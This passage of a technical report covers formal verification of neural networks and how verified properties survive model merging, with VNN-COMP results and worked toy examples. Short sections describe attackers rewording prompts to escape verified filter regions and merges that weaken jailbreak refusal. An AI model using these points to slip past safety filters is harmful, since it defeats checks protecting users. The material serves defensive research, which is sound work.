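The other declaration, isomorphic-to, is for networks with the same structure and different weights, which describes a parent and the merged model in most merges. A developer who wants to know whether the merged detector's score stays within 1 of parent A's can write:

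```
(declare-network parent
  (declare-input XP real [1])
  (declare-output YP real [1]))
(declare-network merged
  (isomorphic-to parent)
  (declare-input XM real [1])
  (declare-output YM real [1]))
(assert (== XP[0] XM[0]))
(assert (>= XP[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= XP[0] 2.0))
(assert (or (> (- YP[0] YM[0]) 1.0)
            (> (- YM[0] YP[0]) 1.0)))
```

The first assertion gives both networks the same input. Without it, the verifier could compare parent A at x = 2 with the merged model at x = 1, which would not isolate the effect of the merge. The last assertion is true when the two scores differ by more than 1 in either direction. Parent A scores 4x and the merged model 2x, so they differ by 2 at x = 1, and the query is satisfiable. With 4.0 in place of 1.0 it would be unsatisfiable, since the difference on [1, 2] is never more than 4. The limit of 1 is parent A's margin. A's score is at least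 4 on [1, 2], so a merged score that never fell more than 1 below it could not fall below 3.

Before version 2.0, comparing two networks required joining them into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues point out that the verifier then examined a file that nobody deployed, and that it couldn't reuse its analysis of one network for the other. The isomorphic-to line signals that this reuse is possible. Verifiers don't have to support queries about two networks, and the standard lets a tool report that it handles only one at a time. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to the new version and that VNN-COMP 2026 would use it.

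### A filter for sentences: safeNLP

Text is harder to specify than a count of suspicious operations, because there is no obvious way to write "every rewording of this question" as ranges of numbers. The safeNLP benchmark, part of VNN-COMP, shows how researchers get around this. In one of its two tasks, a small network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to disclose. In the other, it has to recognise medical questions. One suggested use for verified networks like these is to screen the inputs of larger language systems.

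To build a specification, the researchers start with one sentence from the class that the network must recognise. They generate variants of it that should keep its meaning, some with changed characters or words and some that the language model Vicuna has rephrased entirely. An embedding model called Sentence-BERT turns the variants into vectors, which in this benchmark have 30 numbers each. For each of the 30 positions, the researchers take the smallest and the largest value among the variants. Those ranges form a box, and the specification is

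for all v in the box, f₁(v) > f₂(v),

where f₁ is the network's score for the right class and f₂ its score for the other. As a query, this takes 60 bounds on the input and one assertion that f₁ is at most f₂.

The verifier examines a tiny network with 128 hidden units and about 4,200 weights. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger. VNN-COMP used 1,080 of these specifications in 2025 and allowed 20 seconds for each.

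### The gap between vectors and sentences

A proof about a box of vectors is not yet a proof about sentences, a difference that *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the embedding gap. Although every sentence has a vector, most vectors correspond to no sentence. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and three variants of a question landed at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). The box around them would run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second, and its corner at (0.4, 0.9) might correspond to nothing anyone could type. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, many of which might also correspond to no sentence.

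The verifier has to prove the specification for all these meaningless points, which makes the proof harder and can make it fail because of an input that will never occur. Smaller boxes are easier to verify, but they contain fewer real sentences, and a proof for a box that contains only the original sentence covers no other sentence. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. Boxes built from variants were easier to verify and contained more real sentences than boxes of a fixed size around each sentence, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

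A box can also contain the vector of a sentence with the wrong meaning. In one example from Casadio and colleagues, the original sentence asks whether the other party is human, but Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If the new sentence's vector lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often this happens and reporting it along with the share of boxes that the verifier proved.

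The larger worry for a security team is still an attacker who rewords a request until it falls outside every box. The share of proven boxes doesn't measure this risk. The team can estimate it better by collecting new variants, preferably written by people trying to break the filter, and counting how many fall inside a verified box.

Merging can widen the gap without changing the verified network. Suppose a developer freezes the small classifier and merges a fine-tuned version of the embedding model into the original. The proof about the classifier still holds, since its weights and the boxes have not changed. But the merged embedding model may map the same sentences to different vectors, which may fall outside the old boxes. The developer has to compute new boxes from the merged embedding model and verify the classifier on them.

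### Proofs of the wrong thing

A specification can be true but useless, for example when its input region is empty. One swapped pair among 8,000 bounds is enough to cause this. If someone swaps the toy detector's bounds and asserts that X[0] is at least 2 and at most 1, no number satisfies both, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network and the verifier correctly reports a proof.

Before trusting a proof, a developer should delete the output assertion and run the query again. The query should now be satisfiable, because any input in the region satisfies it. It also helps to run the full query on a network that ought to fail. The base model is usually such a network, because it hasn't learned the parents' task. If the base detector, which scores 2 at x = 1, passes the specification, something is wrong with the query.

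Mistakes about units are harder to notice. Suppose the detector's input is the number of suspicious operations divided by 100, and an analyst writes the region in raw counts, from 100 to 200. The region isn't empty, and the query looks reasonable. But the base detector scores at least 200 on this region and passes, even though it fails on the scaled inputs from 1 to 1.5 that it will receive in use. Only the second test would catch this error.

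A region can also leave out the attack. This usually happens when someone chooses a region, such as a small box around each known sample, because it is easy to describe rather than because attackers stay inside it. Padding a malicious program with thousands of harmless functions takes little effort and immediately moves the program outside the box. Chen and colleagues instead began by listing what attackers could do with little effort, then looked for a formula that covered it.

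Some properties, such as harmlessness, have no known formula. People disagree about what "harmless" means, and harm often depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. Cordeiro and colleagues note that usually nobody can define the set of inputs a network will meet in use, so developers approximate it with small regions around the training data. A developer who verifies that a filter flags every vector in 500 boxes around known harmful requests should report exactly that, and should not call the filter "verified harmless", because the verifier did not check harmlessness.

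### Generating queries from readable statements

Several of these mistakes come from writing low-level queries by hand. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe a tool that generates them. The developer writes the specification once, in the units that people use, and states what should be true instead of what a counterexample would look like. For the toy detector with its input in raw counts, the specification could read:

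```
@network
detector : Tensor Rat [1] -> Tensor Rat [1]

scale : Tensor Rat [1] -> Tensor Rat [1]
scale count = foreach i . count ! i / 100.0

@property
flagsMalware : Bool
flagsMalware = forall count .
  100.0 <= count ! 0 <= 200.0 =>
    detector (scale count) ! 0 >= 3.0
```

A security analyst who knows nothing about verifiers could check the last two lines. Vehicle applies the scaling, reverses the output condition and writes the queries. It can also translate the same statement into a training objective, so that the network learns the property the verifier will later check. A third translation produces a form that a theorem prover can use. Vehicle's type system rejects some errors before verification starts, such as a reference to an input that doesn't exist. It would still accept a swapped pair of bounds, because a specification with an empty input region is logically valid.

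CAISAR, another tool of this kind, works with more verifiers, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, and can combine several. Both tools can read a dataset and generate a specification for each item, so the developer doesn't have to copy thousands of samples into queries.

Vehicle also helps to separate the parts of an argument that a merge affects from the parts that it doesn't. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, the first paper on the tool, used it to prove that a simulated car steered by a network of over 20,000 nodes never leaves the road, provided that the crosswind changes slowly and the position sensor is accurate to within 0.25 units. The later paper divides such a proof into three steps:

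1. If the steering component meets a certain condition, the car stays on the road.
2. If a network meets a matching condition on its scaled inputs, the steering component built from it meets the first condition.
3. This particular network meets the condition on its scaled inputs.

The first two steps hold for any network, so after a merge a developer has to prove only the third again, because it is about one particular set of weights. Vehicle records a hash of the network file with the result.

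The same division works for a malware filter whose inputs are counts and sizes, because the scaling is simple arithmetic. For text, it fails at the second step, where an embedding model, itself a large neural network, takes the place of scaling. Nobody can prove that the embedding model places every rewording of a forbidden request inside a verified box.

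## Verifying each parent model before the merge

A developer who has written a specification should run a verifier on every parent before merging. If a parent violates the specification, the developer can reject or retrain it, and won't blame the merge for a fault the parent already had. If the parent passes, the run also produces numbers, such as the parent's margin, that help the developer judge the merged model.

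The leading verifiers combine interval propagation, linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound. A network with two hidden units is small enough to try all three by hand:

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

For x between 0 and 1, both units pass their inputs through unchanged, so g(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. Suppose the specification requires g(x) ≥ 0.5 for all x in [0, 1].

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation pushes a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value that can enter a unit, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the bottom of its input's range and each negative weight by the top, then adds everything up. For the highest value it swaps top and bottom. It then applies ReLU to both ends. For g on [0, 1]:

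1. x + 1 lies in [1, 2] and x lies in [0, 1].
2. Neither range contains a negative number, so ReLU leaves both as they are.
3. The difference is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The resulting interval, [0, 2], is correct but too wide to prove g(x) ≥ 0.5. Its lower bound uses x = 0 in the first unit and x = 1 in the second, but x cannot have both values at once. Interval arithmetic does not track the dependence between units that share an input, and in deep networks the error usually grows from layer to layer.

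Splitting the region tightens the bounds. On [0, 0.5] the two units lie in [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so g lies in [0.5, 1.5]. On [0.5, 1] they lie in [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], which gives the same bounds on g. The halves cover the whole region, so these bounds prove the specification. A piece of width w gives a lower bound of 1 − w, so proving g(x) ≥ 0.9 would take ten pieces. That is manageable for one input, but cutting each of safeNLP's 30 inputs into ten would produce 10³⁰ boxes.

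Interval bounds are sometimes enough to verify a parent model. In parent A of the toy detector, the first hidden unit lies in [2, 4] when x is in [1, 2], and the second is always zero, so the score lies in [4, 8]. The lower bound of 4 is the true minimum because there is no subtraction in which the shared input could cancel.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the input by bounding the unit with a linear formula in x instead of two numbers. For g on [0, 1], the verifier first shows that neither unit's input is ever negative, so it can replace each ReLU with its input. This gives g(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1, which proves the specification without splitting.

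This was exact because both units were stable, meaning that their inputs never changed sign. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU has a bend inside the range, and the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

Now extend the region to [−2, 1] and require only that g(x) ≥ 0. This is true, since g is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. But both units are now unstable. To bound g from below, the verifier takes the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second, which g subtracts:

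g(x) ≥ α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/3.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side has a minimum of −1 over the region. With α = 1/3, the x's cancel and it equals −1/3 everywhere, which is the highest lower bound any slope gives. The true minimum is 0, but this bound is still too loose for the verifier to prove the specification.

CROWN, a widely used version of this method, handles larger networks by working backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, substitutes in the previous layer's formulas, and repeats until only the inputs are left. The lowest value of the resulting linear formula over a box is easy to find, because each input goes to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Newer versions adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the bound.

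### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can pick an unstable unit and treat its two cases separately. Within each case ReLU is linear, so that unit no longer contributes any error. For g on [−2, 1], splitting on the second unit gives:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and g(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and g(x) = ReLU(x + 1), which is never negative.

Both cases satisfy g(x) ≥ 0, and one of them applies to every input, so the proof is finished. On a larger network the verifier repeats these steps:

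1. Compute a bound for the current case.
2. If the bound meets the threshold, close the case.
3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample and stop if there is one.
4. If there isn't, split on another unit, or cut an input's range in two, and go back to step 1 for both parts.

For ReLU networks this procedure can be complete. Once the verifier has split on every unstable unit, the network is linear in each remaining case, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. But n unstable units produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for twenty units, although a good verifier closes most branches long before it has split on all of them.

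### Why verification can take exponential time

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even in simple cases, and that modern verifiers can need time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Better programming is unlikely to remove this worst case. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but finding one can be as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

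SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark, shows why. It turns a classic logic puzzle called 3-SAT into questions about networks. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and one hidden unit can detect that:

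ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

This equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The puzzle allows only 0 and 1 as inputs, so a second output has to rule out values such as a = 0.5. It can add up terms like ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0 can solve the puzzle. Nobody knows a method that always solves 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

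Not every problem is as slow to solve as the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, some with as many as 100 variables. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, contains small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Some of its problems originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Still, a developer has no guarantee in advance that a verifier will finish, since it may settle one parent in two seconds and run out of time on another of the same size.

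### What verifiers managed at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is the best public evidence of what these tools can do. Each question has a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 18 questions the same weight as one of 1,080.

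*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won the main track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 out of 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6), PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5). Vibecheck was new to the competition, and a team at Stony Brook University had the coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

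The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proven | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Filters sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
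| ViT | Classifies images (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| MalBeWare | Classifies malware | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| cGAN | Generates images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95.2% |
| CIFAR100 | Classifies images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| VGG16 | Classifies images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

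"Solved" means the tool reached a correct verdict, which may be that the specification is false. On safeNLP, 61% of the specifications were false, even though the benchmark's networks had been trained to resist attacks inside those same boxes. A developer with such a filter would have proofs for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes.

MalBeWare is the closest of these to the components in this report. It has 50 specifications for each of three malware classifiers. α,β-CROWN proved 121 of the 150 combinations and found counterexamples to the other 29. SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching, solved 149 of them. So a malware classifier with a million parameters can be easy for a verifier to handle. However, Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark when they published, so the proofs can't be linked to any specific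 change an attacker might make to a file.

The tools' developers also chose the settings for these results, and some teams use a different approach for each benchmark. Someone running the same tools for the first time may do worse.

A developer can verify each parent model in the same order as SuperSimple. The first step is to search for counterexamples, which takes little compute and is often enough to decide a specification. On safeNLP, this search found all 662 violations. SuperSimple then used linear bounds to prove 161 of the 418 true specifications, and only the rest needed branch-and-bound.

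### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

In the table, α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those about the two ViT networks, which have fewer than 80,000 each. The choice of questions partly explains the difference. The ViT benchmark excludes every image that a simple linear-bound method could verify and every image for which an attack succeeded, so only the hard cases remain. Some of VGG16's 18 specifications change only a single pixel. Such a small change leaves most hidden units stable, even in a large network, and stable units need no splitting.

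Transformers are also harder to verify because they multiply input-dependent values together and use functions such as softmax, which are harder to bound with linear functions than ReLU is. Even the transformers in this benchmark are simplified versions with two or three layers.

The number of inputs can affect how hard a network is to verify more than the number of parameters does. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 questions. A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. LSNC-ReLU has six inputs and 275 parameters, but its specifications cover large ring-shaped regions instead of small boxes around examples. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 questions, while PyRAT and NNV, another established tool, found a few counterexamples but didn't prove any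 of the specifications.

Training also strongly affects how easily a network can be verified. Some developers penalise loose bounds during training to make verification easier. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, on which α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Widening one of the networks raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images on which the verifier could prove it correct and robust fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and timeouts more than doubled. Networks trained for regions four times as wide had fewer timeouts, about 1.3%, but their ordinary accuracy was only about 57%.

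Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. ReluSplitter, a tool behind another of the benchmarks, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are unstable. The example g shows how this can work. On [0, 1], its first unit equals x + 1, and so does

1.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

If we replace the first unit with this, g still equals 1 everywhere, but both new units are unstable. The best lower bound from straight lines drops from 1 to 0.75, so a verifier that must prove g(x) ≥ 0.9 now has to split. For the same reason, a merged model that behaves almost exactly like its parent may take far longer to verify.

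### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers have bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The published counts combine these two kinds of error. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

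If a tool wrongly returns "proven" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the competition still awards it 10 points. On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported proving all 200 specifications, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This might be a real advance, but the benchmark's creators removed the images with known counterexamples and warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools. On another benchmark, about distribution shift, ACT got seven of the eight false specifications wrong. Its ViT result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

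SobolBox has a more basic problem, which its developer acknowledges. Its "proven" verdicts are unsound because it only samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes it finds, and checks that none of them breaks the specification. These verdicts still earn points, so anyone choosing a verifier should look at how it reaches its verdicts as well as where it ranked.

In 2025 SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, had no true specifications, so a tool that could prove nothing might still do well. The 2026 version has 60 specifications, and five tools proved the same 14. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct verdicts and one wrong one, which kept it out of first place on this benchmark. Vibecheck gave 53 correct verdicts and left the rest undecided. NeuralSAT gave 27 correct verdicts and eight wrong ones.

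Some disagreements between tools come from rounding rather than bugs. In 2025 the organisers found that a counterexample could break a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the results twice, once requiring counterexamples to break the specification exactly and once accepting those that missed by up to a millionth. The lenient rule raised SobolBox's wrong verdicts from 55 to 437 and CORA's from 2 to 20, because each additional counterexample contradicted any tool that had returned "proven" for the same problem. In 2026 a counterexample had to break the specification exactly, on a fixed software setup, before it could count against another tool's proof.

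A developer can avoid most of these borderline cases by verifying a slightly stricter requirement than necessary. If the detector must score at least 3, the query can require 3.01. Running a second verifier also helps, preferably one that shares no code with the first. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple use the same library to compute their bounds, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

### Proof certificates

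A better safeguard than a second opinion is a proof that a separate program can check. For "violated", the counterexample already does this job. For "proven", the verifier has to write down its reasoning. The proof that g(x) ≥ 0 on [−2, 1] fits in a few lines:

1. Split on whether x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0.
2. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(x + 1) ≥ x + 1, so g(x) ≥ 1.
3. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(x + 1) ≥ 0, so g(x) ≥ 0.

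The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the inequalities in each case follow. It doesn't have to choose splits or tune slopes, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to trust. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) also recommends proofs that an external, reliable program can check.

Marabou, a verifier that can produce such certificates, stores each one as a tree with a branch for each split. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues note that certificates also use a lot of memory, and that verifiers have to switch off some of their faster methods to produce them.

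As a remedy, Elboher and colleagues propose proving the specification on a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The certificate then has two parts, a proof about the small network and a proof that it encloses the original. For g on [0, 1], for instance, one could remove the second unit and subtract the whole range [0, 1] in its place. The smaller network is enough to prove that g(x) ≥ 0, since ReLU(x + 1) is at least 1. It can't prove that g(x) ≥ 0.5, so for that specification the method would have to restore some detail and try again. To save work, the method looks for a certificate only after an ordinary verifier has returned "proven". They describe this as work in progress and have not yet measured how much it saves.

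VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates for proofs, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until more tools support certificates, a developer might reserve them for the specifications that matter most. Checking a certificate also won't detect a wrong query or a deployed network that rounds numbers differently from the verified one.

### What to keep for after the merge

A bare "proven" is of little use once the weights change. For each parent and each specification, the developer should keep the details behind the verdict. For parent A of the toy detector they are short:

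| Record | Parent A on [1, 2] |
|---|---|
| Highest threshold proven | 4 |
| Margin above the required 3 | 1 |
| Lowest score found by running the network | 4, at x = 1 |
| Range of each hidden unit | [2, 4] and [0, 0] |
| Splits and slopes used | none |

Finding the margin may take extra work because a verifier often stops as soon as its bound passes the threshold. A proof that the score is at least 3 may not show that the minimum is 4. The developer can repeat the query with higher thresholds. For parent A, 3.5 and 4 would succeed and 4.5 would produce a counterexample. The true minimum lies between the highest threshold proven and the lowest score found, and only the proven threshold is safe to use as the margin.

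The ranges of the hidden units show which units are stable and how far each is from changing sign. The split tree and the slopes record how the verifier reached its proof. Finding them again can take a lot of computation, and a later run on the merged model may be able to start from them.

The record should also include unknown verdicts and how long the verifier ran. Otherwise, if a verifier times out on the merged model, nobody will know whether the merge made verification harder or the parent had never passed either.

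The record should include the verifier's exact version and settings, any random seed, the number format and the hardware, as well as the hashes of the weights and the query file. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python used to check counterexamples, because a different setup could change the verdict on a borderline input.

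## When a proven property survives the merge

Parents A and B of the toy detector both score at least 3 on [1, 2], as the specification requires, but their average scores only 2x and fails for every x below 1.5. Subtracting the base's weights, which are all 1, from each parent's shows what went wrong:

τ_A = (1, −1) for the hidden weights and (1, −1) for the output weights

τ_B = (−1, 1) for the hidden weights and (−1, 1) for the output weights

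The task vectors add up to zero, so task arithmetic with equal coefficients returns the base model, whatever the coefficient. The base model never met the specification.

The plain average gives the same result. In parent A, the path through the first hidden unit has weights 2 and 2, which multiply to 4. Averaging with B's zeros halves both weights, so the path contributes 1·1 = 1. The path through the second unit contributes another 1, so the total is 2x instead of 4x. The gap would grow with more layers. If the same pattern continued through eight layers, each parent would score 256x and the average would still score 2x.

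Qu and Horvath observed a similar effect in trained networks. They averaged two eight-layer linear networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from different starting points. Merging made the weights smaller in most layers, and the part of the signal that depended on the input shrank towards zero as it passed through the network. In the last layers the constant bias terms outweighed it, so the output hardly depended on the input. A malware detector in that state would give nearly every file the same score. A common base usually prevents this, though not for A and B.

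### Merging without data has a worst case

A cleverer merging method might seem able to avoid such failures. Xu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation*, proved that no method can always avoid them if it sees only the weights. Their first theorem covers every deterministic method that turns two different parents into one model without looking at data. For any such method and any two parents, there are two datasets for which:

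- each parent has almost no error on its own dataset;
- the merged model's error on the two datasets together is as large as one likes;
- some other model has almost no error on both.

The proof uses linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For example, suppose the parents have weights (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first parent's dataset contains only the input (10, 0), the second's contains only (0, 10), and the correct answer for both inputs is 20. Each parent is right on its own dataset, but the only linear model that gets both inputs right has weights (2, 2).

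Now suppose the first parent's input is instead (0, 10) and the second's is (10, 0), with the correct answer 0 for both. The same two parents are still right, but now only the weights (0, 0) get both inputs right. A method that uses only the parents' weights has to return the same model in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Its error has no upper limit, because it grows in proportion to the inputs and answers.

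Real parent models come from training, so their weights contain information about their data, but the second theorem of Xu and colleagues shows that this information can be incomplete. The theorem uses a learning algorithm that separates two classes with the widest possible gap, as a support vector machine does. The learned boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, so examples further away do not affect the weights.

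Suppose one parent learns from a malicious example at (1, 0) and a harmless one at (−1, 0), and calls an input malicious if its first number is positive. The other parent learns from a malicious example at (0, 1) and a harmless one at (0, −1), and looks only at the second number. Their average calls an input malicious if the two numbers have a positive sum. If the first parent's data had also included a malicious example at (2, −10), it would have learned the same rule and classified that example correctly. The average would have called it harmless, since 2 − 10 = −8. Training one classifier on all five examples would have avoided the mistake.

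Xu and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and don't contradict the practical success of merging. The theorems don't establish how often such data occur. They assume only that each parent does well on its own dataset, so they leave open whether a method can preserve a property that both parents share. A method that returned parent A unchanged would preserve it but would hardly count as merging. The toy detector shows that mixing the weights can break even a shared property.

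Xu and colleagues propose a remedy, ProDistill, which uses a few unlabelled examples for each task to choose merge coefficients that make each layer's output resemble that of the parent models. This raised average performance by up to 6.14% on image tasks, but the merged model still comes without a proof.

### What honest parents lose in practice

Experiments on trained models show that a merge can destroy one safety behaviour and keep another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small language model Gemma-3-1B-IT. They trained one on the CARES dataset to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and the other on the WildJailbreak dataset to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They then merged the two with equal weights by four methods, including SLERP, which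 interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm-rating parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

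No merged model could still rate harm. Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so scores this low probably mean that the models often gave no rating. Refusal survived much better, but the share of jailbreaks that were not refused still rose by more than half, from 12.0% for the refusal parent to 18.9% for the linear average.

Choudhary and colleagues trace the imbalance to the size of the task vectors. In every layer, the refusal parent's vector was four to five times as long as the harm-rating parent's, partly because the refusal parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the harm-rating parent on about 9,000. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so they didn't point in opposite directions. When the researchers retrained the refusal parent on only 9,000 examples, the linear average still rated just 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES reached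 20.0%, but it then refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The study covers one small model and one pair of skills, and the researchers didn't try unequal coefficients, which might have helped.

*DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki et al., 2025) gives a geometric reason why the longer task vector dominates the merge. If two task vectors are perpendicular and one is five times as long as the other, their sum points almost exactly along the longer one. The cosine of the angle between the sum and the longer vector is 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the shorter vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

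They also measured how ordinary training choices affect a merge, using the image model CLIP fine-tuned for eight classification tasks. Merging eight similarly trained parents with TIES gave an average accuracy of 74.0%. When one parent had trained with a learning rate ten times as high, which made its task vector five to seven times as long, the average fell to 59.1%. When all eight had trained with label smoothing, a common technique that makes a classifier less confident, the average was 54.5%. In all three cases the parents averaged between 89% and 90%, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

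These are losses of accuracy, not of a safety property, but they are still useful to a developer with verified parents. Comparing the lengths of the task vectors takes almost no computation and can show that one parent is likely to dominate the merged model. Less confident parents may also have smaller margins, because label smoothing narrows the gap between the highest score and the others.

Robustness to attack varies just as widely between merges. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) tested merged language models against DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small changes to the spelling of words. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the score of a merge of a general model with a mathematics model dropped from 92.8% to 90.4%. The score of a merge of the general model with a coding model dropped from 10.6% to 0.1%, though that merge was hardly usable before the attack. These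 figures compare each merged model with and without the attack, so they don't measure how much robustness was lost in merging.

Other merges have kept or improved safety. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), ten pairwise merges of specialised Llama-2 models, at two sizes, complied with none of the plain harmful requests in a standard test set. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merged fine-tuned models with their safety-trained originals, which often brought the success rate of harmful requests back down to nearly the original's. This is plausible because such a merge moves the weights back towards those of a model that refuses. A developer can't predict from these studies how a new merge will behave.

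### When only the last layer differs

There is one common situation in which a proof about the parents carries over to the merged model. Suppose that the parents share every layer except the last, and that the last layer is linear, with no ReLU after it. Write h(x) for the hidden values that reach the last layer. Parent i then computes

fᵢ(x) = Vᵢh(x) + bᵢ,

where Vᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and biases of its last layer. Merging these with coefficients αᵢ gives

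f_merged(x) = (α₁V₁ + … + αₙVₙ)h(x) + (α₁b₁ + … + αₙbₙ) = α₁f₁(x) + … + αₙfₙ(x).

So for every input, the merged model's output is the weighted average of the parents' outputs. This isn't true of merging in general.

Now suppose a verifier has proven, for every parent, that the output lies in Y for all x in X. Suppose also that the coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, and that Y is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A weighted average of points in Y with these coefficients is also in Y. The merged output therefore lies in Y for every x in X, and nobody has to run a verifier again.

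Many useful conditions are convex, including any list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Examples are "the score is at least 3", "the score is between 3 and 10" and "class 1 scores higher than every other class".

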